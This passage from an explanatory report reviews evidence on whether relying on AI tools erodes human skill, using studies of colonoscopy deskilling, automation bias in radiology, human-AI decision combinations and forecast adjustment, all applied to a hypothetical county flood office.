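*Responsibility gaps and technology: Old wine in new bottles?* argues that the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility. One is about the importance of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, which we feel towards people because of what they do. An officer who did everything right isn't responsible for the injuries if being responsible means that others may fairly resent her, but she is if it means owing them an explanation. Learning more about the gauge won't settle which meaning matters, whether knowingly taking a risk is enough for responsibility, or whether it is bad in itself for a serious harm to have no culprit.

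Other disagreements are about facts. Investigators can establish whether a careful officer would have noticed the error and whether the developer had seen similar failures elsewhere. Researchers can test whether people who share a decision with a machine feel less responsible, and whether the public blames them anyway. The accidents Elish studied show that an operator can become a moral crumple zone, but a few famous cases can't establish how often this happens.

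The practical case against culpability gaps also depends partly on facts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect that people who can avoid blame will take less care. If officers checked forecasts just as carefully when nobody could blame them, that objection would be much weaker. Their concern about compensation would remain, but a county could meet it with a fund that pays injured passengers without requiring proof of fault.

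## Does unaided skill decline, and does it recover?

Researchers have rarely tested how people perform without a tool they have become used to. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy and from online experiments that lasted an hour or less. Some of it concerns experts losing a skill, and some concerns beginners failing to gain one. The rest may show only that people briefly try less hard after the tool is taken away.

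### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill at this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

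*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using such a tool at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that randomly switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change so that doctors had time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

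| Examinations | Total | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be small or very large. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. Omer Ahmad of University College London called the result "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

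The evidence for deskilling comes from comparing the periods before and after the tool arrived, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. The random switching doesn't make this a randomised test of deskilling, because it only makes AI-on days comparable with AI-off days after the tool arrived, when every doctor had already worked with AI.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men (45 per cent, up from 38), which should have raised it because men have more adenomas. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They had no record of why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or of how long the doctors had spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their looking, so they couldn't adjust for either. Poland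 also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The detection rate with AI is also puzzling. In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same device raised detection by about 20 per cent, but the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with it than they had before it arrived. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain the low detection both with and without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overestimated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. If they are right, the tool offset only about half of the loss it had caused.

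Critics have pointed out that other measures did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. If doctors were missing only small growths, patients would be harmed less than the main result suggests. But doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so the study could have missed even a substantial decline.

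The fall was also very uneven. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the fourteen men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. People with unusually good results in one period often have more ordinary results in the next, even if their skill stays the same, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the pattern.

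In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that something changed but call it "skill reallocation". With an AI looking for growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. However, the Polish study measured how doctors performed on days without AI, when they needed exactly those skills. In a reply published alongside the letter, the Polish team described its work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

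### Three years in a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for much longer and found no decline. One Japanese centre put an AI tool in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers tracked results from 2021 to 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the tool to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also divided the doctors into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of examinations before the tool arrived, and low detectors.

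Both high and low detectors got better at finding adenomas with the tool. Without it, the high detectors also kept improving, while the low detectors showed no significant change. This is nearly the opposite of the Polish pattern, in which detection fell most at the centres with the best records.

The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised, as *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes. It also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so the high detectors might have improved just as much, or more, through three years of ordinary practice. The result is good evidence against a large fall in these doctors' detection rate, but it can't show whether they did better or worse than they would have without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the findings reassuring but warns that some of the researchers had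 helped develop the tool. It also attributes the Polish decline especially to "less experienced endoscopists", which can't be right, because the Polish study included only experienced ones.

A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, highlights the more serious growths in the Japanese data. Doctors found significantly more adenomas of at least 6 millimetres when they worked without the tool, and more than twice as much invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the tool distracts doctors with tiny growths that rarely matter.

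If so, the detection rate is a poor measure of skill, because a doctor could raise it by finding many tiny growths while missing a few dangerous ones. But the letter's title states that the tool "reduces" the detection of cancer, which the data can't establish because patients were not randomly assigned to rooms. Although the researchers matched the two groups, patients with more worrying symptoms could still have ended up more often in the rooms without the tool. The letter is also about how doctors perform *with* the tool, and does not suggest that they had become worse at finding cancer without it.

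### Why the Veterans study can't settle the matter

The largest study of these tools, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), randomised hospitals instead of patients. The US Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities, and the study compared them with 97 others. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others. This is strong evidence that making the tool available helped doctors find more adenomas. Doctors who already had high detection rates gained about as much as those with low ones.

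The VA study isn't evidence about unaided skill, because the researchers didn't know which examinations had used the tool. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three quarters reported using the tool in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance examinations, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The detection rates after the change therefore combine many examinations that used AI with some that didn't.

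That average could hide a fall in unaided detection as large as the Polish one. Suppose doctors used the tool for 80 per cent of examinations, and their detection rate in the rest fell by 6 points. If the tool added 6.75 points when it was on, the overall rate would still rise by the observed 4.2 points. The same rise could have occurred with a smaller benefit from the tool and no loss of unaided skill. Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on deskilling is still undetermined.

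Dominitz compared the question to asking whether drivers with blind-spot warnings become more likely to crash in a car without them. He also asked whether that would matter if the warnings prevented enough accidents. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the AI devices for all its facilities, so it will no longer have facilities without them for comparison.

The study is also relevant to the letter about the Japanese data. How often doctors found adenocarcinoma, the usual form of bowel cancer, did not differ significantly between the two sets of facilities. This does not support the idea that the tool makes doctors miss cancers, although the researchers had no information about the size of growths or how advanced the precancerous ones were.

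### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation researchers studied this problem well before AI was used in colonoscopy. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that automation had left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact but had weakened their thinking skills. The pilots had become worse at keeping track of their situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. However, the Polish team, in its reply, cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills.

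Casner's result fits Bainbridge's argument that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need when it fails. If it also applies to the flood office, after years with a planning tool the officer may still be able to read a map and fill in a bus timetable, but be slow to notice that a gauge has failed or that the planned route no longer makes sense. A test of routine tasks could miss that loss. However, cockpits and offices are only loosely comparable, and pilots have to keep training in a way that few flood officers do.

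### Losing help partway through a task

The pilots and the endoscopists had used automation for months or years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people after about ten minutes of using AI. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three trials and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In the first trial, people worked through 12 fraction problems. The assistant already had each solution, so people could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

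The second trial was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table gives the average results on the last three questions, when nobody had help.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 307 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
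| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

People who had lost the assistant did worse in every trial, but the large gap in the first trial is misleading. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. People in the AI group could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. This exclusion and an attention check removed 3 per cent of the AI group and 25 per cent of the control group. The researchers had therefore removed many of the weakest people from the control group only.

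Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second trial by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the assistant appeared. They excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap in solving shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, which was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant, so the better-designed fractions trial provides only weak evidence that people became less persistent. The reading trial found a significant difference in skipping, but that trial was much smaller and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

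The researchers also asked people in the second trial how they had used the assistant. Sixty-one per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarification. When they later worked without help, the first group solved 65 per cent of the problems and the second group solved 76 per cent. The kind of help may not have caused this difference, because people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions from the start.

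The remaining 12 per cent said they hadn't used the assistant. They solved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. Neither group had help from AI, so they probably differed in some other way, such as patience or ability. A similar difference could explain why the people who asked for answers did badly. All the groups scored similarly on the early test, but its three easy problems were too few to detect small differences in ability or motivation.

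These results don't look much like deskilling, because people who could add fractions at the start of a 15-minute session are unlikely to have forgotten how by the end. The control group may have done better simply because it had just practised on a dozen problems, while many in the AI group had not. Those who lost the assistant may also have put in less effort, especially as they would earn the same whatever they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. They warn that this effect could build up over months of use, but the trials can't show whether it would do so or disappear by the next morning.

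The customer support agents who lost their assistant in an outage worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so suddenly losing an assistant doesn't always make people worse at their work. Unlike the people in these trials, the agents had used the assistant on the job and had probably learned from its suggestions.

The flood officer also has much stronger reasons to keep trying than someone earning a few dollars for an online study. But if the planning tool fails halfway through an evacuation, even a short loss of effort could affect residents about as much as a loss of skill would over the next ten minutes.

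### Beginners who learn with help

The deputy is a different case because he is still learning the job. The coding experiment described earlier is direct evidence about never-skilling. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave engineers a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz, and the others scored 67 per cent. Because the library was new, the gap reflects what the engineers learned, not the loss of an old skill. Those with AI also understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code.

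The assistant's users also saved no significant amount of time on average. Those who handed over the whole task finished somewhat faster but learned less about the library. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant, three of which involved enough thinking to preserve learning. As in the fractions trial, people chose their own approach, so those who learned most may simply have been people who already preferred to think.

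Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, measured unaided skill before and after assistance. The 132 people in their analysis solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, then alone for eight more. People with the AI could ask it for help once per puzzle, for a small points deduction. It revealed the position of one object to some people and of three objects to others.

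Most people improved, including those with the AI. On average, people with the more informative AI did about as well afterwards as people who had never had one. Those with the less informative AI did somewhat worse, but the difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that access to an AI prevented learning.

Wu and colleagues found a stronger result among heavy users. They compared 24 people who asked the AI for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles with people who had started at a similar level but used no AI. In the final test, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly, against 4.99 for the non-users, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. Light users did at least as well as the non-users they were matched with. But the matching relied on only eight minutes of early results, and people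 who were struggling to find a method would naturally have asked for more help. Slow learning may therefore have led to heavy use as well as resulting from it.

Beginners may not notice that they are learning less. In the group with the more informative AI, people who started with lower scores were more confident that they had found a strategy than people who started with higher scores, even though they did worse on the final test. Without AI, lower and higher scorers were about equally confident. A deputy with a good planning tool could likewise overestimate his own skill until he has to plan alone.

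Medical educators have a similar worry about colonoscopy. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial suggested that trainees could come to rely too heavily on AI tools, which could hide poor skills until the tools are removed. Neither the Polish nor the Japanese study tested this, because the Polish doctors were all experts and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. The coding and puzzle experiments don't show that beginners with AI would stay behind, because both covered only a short period of learning.

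### The missing evidence on recovery

None of these studies measured whether people recover a skill they have lost. The Polish centres kept using AI on randomly chosen days, so their doctors never had a long period without it. Liu and colleagues stopped measuring after three questions, and Wu and colleagues after eight minutes. The Finnish accountants who lost their depreciation software did learn to do the work again, but nobody measured how good they became or how long it took.

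In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four medical databases for research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning. He identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on unaided skill after using AI, and concluded that it doesn't show a lasting loss. His review was selective, and the Japanese study also measured unaided detection. But that study found no decline, so it can't show whether doctors recover from one.

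The speed of recovery would help to show what had gone wrong. If the Polish doctors' detection rate returned to normal within a few days of losing the tool, they had probably kept their skill but become used to searching less carefully. If recovery took months of practice, they would more likely have lost part of the skill itself. There is some evidence for the first explanation from an experiment that the Polish team cites, in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI to look for growths.

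It would also affect how a county should prepare. In the simple model of skill given earlier, an officer who handles a tenth of floods herself settles at a skill of 0.36. If she then handled every flood without the tool, she would need eight floods, or about a year's practice in that example, to get above 0.7. These numbers are invented, but real counties face the same problem. If skill takes a year to return, officers can regain it before a planned software replacement, but not in time for a sudden failure.

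### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with the tool and one without it, in random order. This design compares doctors with themselves, so it needs fewer of them. But it works best if the effects of the first period wear off before the second begins. If doctors lose skill while using the tool and don't recover it, those who used the tool first will start the second period less skilled, and the comparison will underestimate the harm.

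It would be safer to keep two groups separate and then take the tool away:

1. Researchers randomly choose some hospitals to get the tool now, while others wait two years. They measure all the doctors' unaided performance before anyone gets it.
2. At the hospitals with the tool, a computer switches it off on random days. This shows how unaided detection changes over time, and comparing it with the waiting hospitals separates the effect of AI from changes that would have happened anyway.
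3. On some of those days, a second doctor repeats the examination straight away. The researchers can then count the growths that the first doctor missed, which is much less affected by how many growths the patients happen to have.
4. After two years, the first group of hospitals gives up the tool for six months. The researchers record whether unaided performance recovers, and how quickly.

The trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and more because each doctor does many examinations. Advanced adenomas, which are more serious growths, are rarer. If doctors normally found one in 6 per cent of examinations, detecting a fall of one fifth would take about 5,600 examinations in each group. An organisation such as the Veterans Health Administration, which performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year,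 could feasibly run a trial of that size.

The Polish trial already withheld AI on randomly chosen days, and its researchers considered this ethical because examinations with and without AI were both part of routine care. Some people would object to withholding a useful tool from patients, and the researchers' argument will weaken if further research shows that the tools prevent cancer.

Trainees would need a separate trial. Researchers could randomly assign some trainees to learn with the tool and others without it, test both groups with the tool off, and see whether the first group catches up after a few months of unaided practice.

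A trial in flood offices would have to use simulations, because no county has enough serious floods. Officers in fifty counties could plan evacuations for the same historical floods before half of the counties got a planning tool, at intervals while those counties used it, and again after they gave it up. The exercises should include a failed gauge or a closed bridge, because the skill of noticing such problems may decline first. Regular tests would give officers practice, which could prevent the decline the trial is meant to measure, so some officers should take only the first and last tests.

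## Can people still catch the tool's errors?

Giving up a skill is safe only if people can still catch the tool's errors without that skill. People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, as when someone who can't cook can tell that a soup is too salty. If officers can judge an evacuation plan without being able to write one, a county can let them stop planning by hand and still rely on human oversight. Otherwise, their oversight will weaken as they rely more on the tool.

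Whether people can still catch the tool's errors probably depends on the error. If a road crew has just reported water on a bridge, the officer needs no planning skill to reject a route over it. But to notice that a plan allows twenty minutes to empty a nursing home that needs an hour, she has to know roughly how long such a building takes to empty. Margondai and colleagues treat checking as a separate skill from deciding what to aim for, and expect it to fade without practice.

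### When review makes the results worse

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a road will stay dry, and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer removes an error when she overrules a wrong answer and adds one when she overrules a correct answer. In the table, she always overrules 2 per cent of the correct answers.

| Tool's errors | Share she catches | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors left |
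|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With the first tool, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors improves the results, while one who catches 30 per cent makes them worse than if nobody had checked. With the better tool, even a reviewer who catches every one of the tool's errors doubles the total number of errors, because there are many more correct answers for her to wrongly overrule.

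If e is the share of answers the tool gets wrong, c the share of those errors she catches and f the share of correct answers she overrules, review reduces errors only when:

ec > (1 − e)f

The reviewer helps only if more than half of her overrides are right. If the tool makes 50 errors and f is 2 per cent, she has to catch more than 38 per cent of the errors. If it makes only 10 errors, with the same f, even catching all of them isn't enough. If she catches 60 per cent of those 10, she helps only if she overrules fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 correct answers.

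This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. With the better tool, the reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the tool's errors prevents 6 errors and adds about 20, so her work is still worthwhile if each error she prevents is more than 3.3 times as harmful as each one she adds. That could easily be true if she prevents missed floods and causes needless evacuations. The calculation also assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, but an officer who rejects a bad route may choose another bad route.

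Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A more reliable tool could therefore lower the share of errors people catch, but it could also make them less likely to overrule correct answers.

A reviewer who uses a tool can be more accurate than both the tool and herself alone only if she can tell when the tool is likely to be wrong. Suppose she is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, and she follows it in half of their disagreements regardless of who is right. She will then be right 87.5 per cent of the time, halfway between her own accuracy and the tool's.

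Hofmann (2026), in *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, simulated 27 kinds of doctor with different levels of competence, certainty and trust in AI. With a tool that was right 60 per cent of the time when choosing between two options, the doctors' accuracy improved by a median of about 16 per cent. When the tool also signalled high confidence in most of its right answers and low confidence in most of its wrong ones, the median improvement was 38 per cent. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, including a reliable confidence signal. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to express 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right.

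### Experiments in which people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the flood officer does.

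Combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The earlier bird and hotel-review examples fit this explanation. The program was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. On the bird pictures, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the program's help. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone, barely better than guessing, and 69 per cent with the program's help, four points lower than the program alone.

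If the explanation is right, a flood officer whose skill fell below the tool's could go from improving its plans to making them worse. But the analysis compared different tasks and people, and did not follow anyone whose skill declined. People who do worse with an AI than it does alone may also still have caught most of its errors. In the table above, the reviewer with the better tool catches 60 per cent of its errors but adds so many new ones that the total is more than twice what the tool made.

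Most of these experiments used older systems that sorted cases into categories, not generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), did a similar analysis for generative AI only, drawing on 420 papers. They found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35 standard deviations. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

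AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date. Still, the shortfall appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to the older systems. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but this result was exploratory and can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

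Doctors have had similar difficulty using a language model's knowledge. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement when doctors received information in stages.

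Even with newer models, it is still hard to know whether to trust the person or the model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules for sending some cases to people and others to a model. On one set of 717 items, people alone were right 46.1 per cent of the time and the better model 53.4 per cent. None of the rules beat the model. A perfect rule, which would always choose whichever of the two was right, would have scored 70.4 per cent. Some of that gap is luck, since two guessers will often be right on different questions. But the result suggests that people sometimes have knowledge the model lacks, and that simple rules can't identify those cases.

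### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Some medical researchers have tested reviewers more directly by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

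The last column below shows the override arithmetic for the average results. Anyone who had accepted all 40 suggestions would have made 12 errors.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

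The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners did. But all three groups departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so even the best group barely improved on the supposed AI. Some of these departures may have been to a neighbouring category and made little difference to a patient.

The experiment can't show how much the wrong suggestions harmed accuracy because the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. Sánchez adds that the 30 per cent error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

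A later eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also describes, did include unaided readings. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. With AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is a form of automation bias in which people miss what the tool fails to flag. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

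*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study of nine people reading brain scans, in which more experienced readers were less swayed by the AI's false alarms. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition.

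The pattern also appears with language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that more senior trainees had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias that junior trainees had. The simulation used written descriptions instead of images, and the size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few trainees.

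These studies suggest that people review better if they have done the task themselves. None of them compared experts who had stayed in practice with experts who hadn't, so they can't show whether an expert keeps that advantage after years of relying on AI. Experienced doctors may be more willing to disagree with the tool for other reasons, such as confidence or seniority.

Reviewers can also make frequent errors without making the whole system worse. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, found 5.0. If the AI had often led radiologists to overlook cancers, more women should have been diagnosed between screenings. The rate of these diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had no group screened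 by AI alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

Sánchez suggests that these tools work well partly because a radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the AI has marked. Checking a written diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The flood officer can check one road against a camera in seconds, but she would have to redo much of the planning to check whether the whole timetable is feasible.

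### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more successful at reviewing a faulty tool. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20 using administrative records. A technical fault fed the program some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions up to the end of 2017.

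Staff were better at noticing when the tool had underestimated risk than when it had overestimated it. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Their judgement seems to have been good, because more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to support services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

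Staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when the program placed a case in the highest-risk category. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases in this category and 57 per cent of those placed there by mistake, so they resisted some false alarms but still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. At lower scores, there was little sign that staff corrected overestimates.

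Staff may have done this without suspecting a fault. They could hear the call and open the original records, which still contained the correct information. Someone who considers that evidence in every case will disagree more often with wrong scores than with correct ones. The flood officer could do the same if she could see the gauges and road cameras as well as the forecast.

The hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before they started using the program. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started work afterwards would do as well. The case is therefore encouraging about the officer, but we can't learn much from it about her deputy, who has always had the tool.

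### Planners who adjust forecasts by hand

Forecasts are harder to check than scans. Doctors can usually find out whether a patient had cancer, but a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of flooding isn't wrong just because the river stayed low. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on excessive trust in machines involves diagnosing something already true, while most research on excessive distrust involves predicting the future. People who see an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

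For decades, companies have used software to predict how much of each product they will sell, and planners have adjusted the figures by hand. In a 2009 paper, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues analyzed more than 60,000 such forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

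Size probably matters because planners make large changes when they know something the software doesn't, such as that a big customer has cancelled an order. A small change may reflect only a feeling that the number looks wrong. Similarly, the flood officer has good reason to change the forecast substantially if she knows that a flood gate has jammed, but much less reason to raise it from 30 per cent to 35 because the sky looks dark. However, optimism leads a planner to order too much stock but a flood officer to evacuate too few people, so she may need to be most suspicious of her downward adjustments.

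The 2009 study involved conventional statistical software. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested a newer arrangement, in which a language model revised an algorithm's recommendation and a person then reviewed the model's proposal. This combination scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, in which only a person or only a language model worked from the algorithm's recommendation. The experiment covered only three inventory problems, but it shows that the average shortfall in the meta-analyses doesn't apply to every task.

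### Whether reviewing can be taught on its own

General training in AI does not seem to be enough for people to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Some then received a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received the unaltered suggestions. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

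To find out whether people can learn to review without learning the task, researchers could recruit people who had never planned an evacuation. One group would spend 40 hours looking for errors in finished plans and hearing which ones they had missed. Another would spend the same time making plans and seeing how they turned out in a simulation. Both groups would then review new plans, including some with kinds of errors that neither group had seen in training.

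If the first group caught as many of the unfamiliar errors as the second and overruled no more sound plans, that would suggest people can learn to review plans without practice at making them. Critics would then have to give up the claim that an officer needs such practice to oversee a planning tool. If the first group did well only on familiar errors, it would have learned something more like a checklist, which would help on an ordinary night but not when a gauge failed in a new way.

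People who already have the skill would need to be studied separately. Researchers could follow officers who stopped planning by hand but kept reviewing plans, and test them on both every year. If their planning got worse but they still caught as many errors as before, the loss of planning skill would matter much less for oversight. If both got worse, the officers' reviews would be getting weaker even though they were doing them every week.

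Margondai and colleagues suggest that organisations insert known errors into people's work and measure how many of them people catch. A flood office should do this in drills, where a missed error couldn't send a bus into floodwater. It should also count the sound plans that officers reject, because an officer who rejected every plan would catch every error.

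## Do people feel and bear less responsibility?

An officer who misses a planted error in a drill may have lost the skill to spot it, or she may no longer think of the plan as hers. Researchers have tested whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with software, with conflicting results. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared the software with different things.

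### When the software leaves one option

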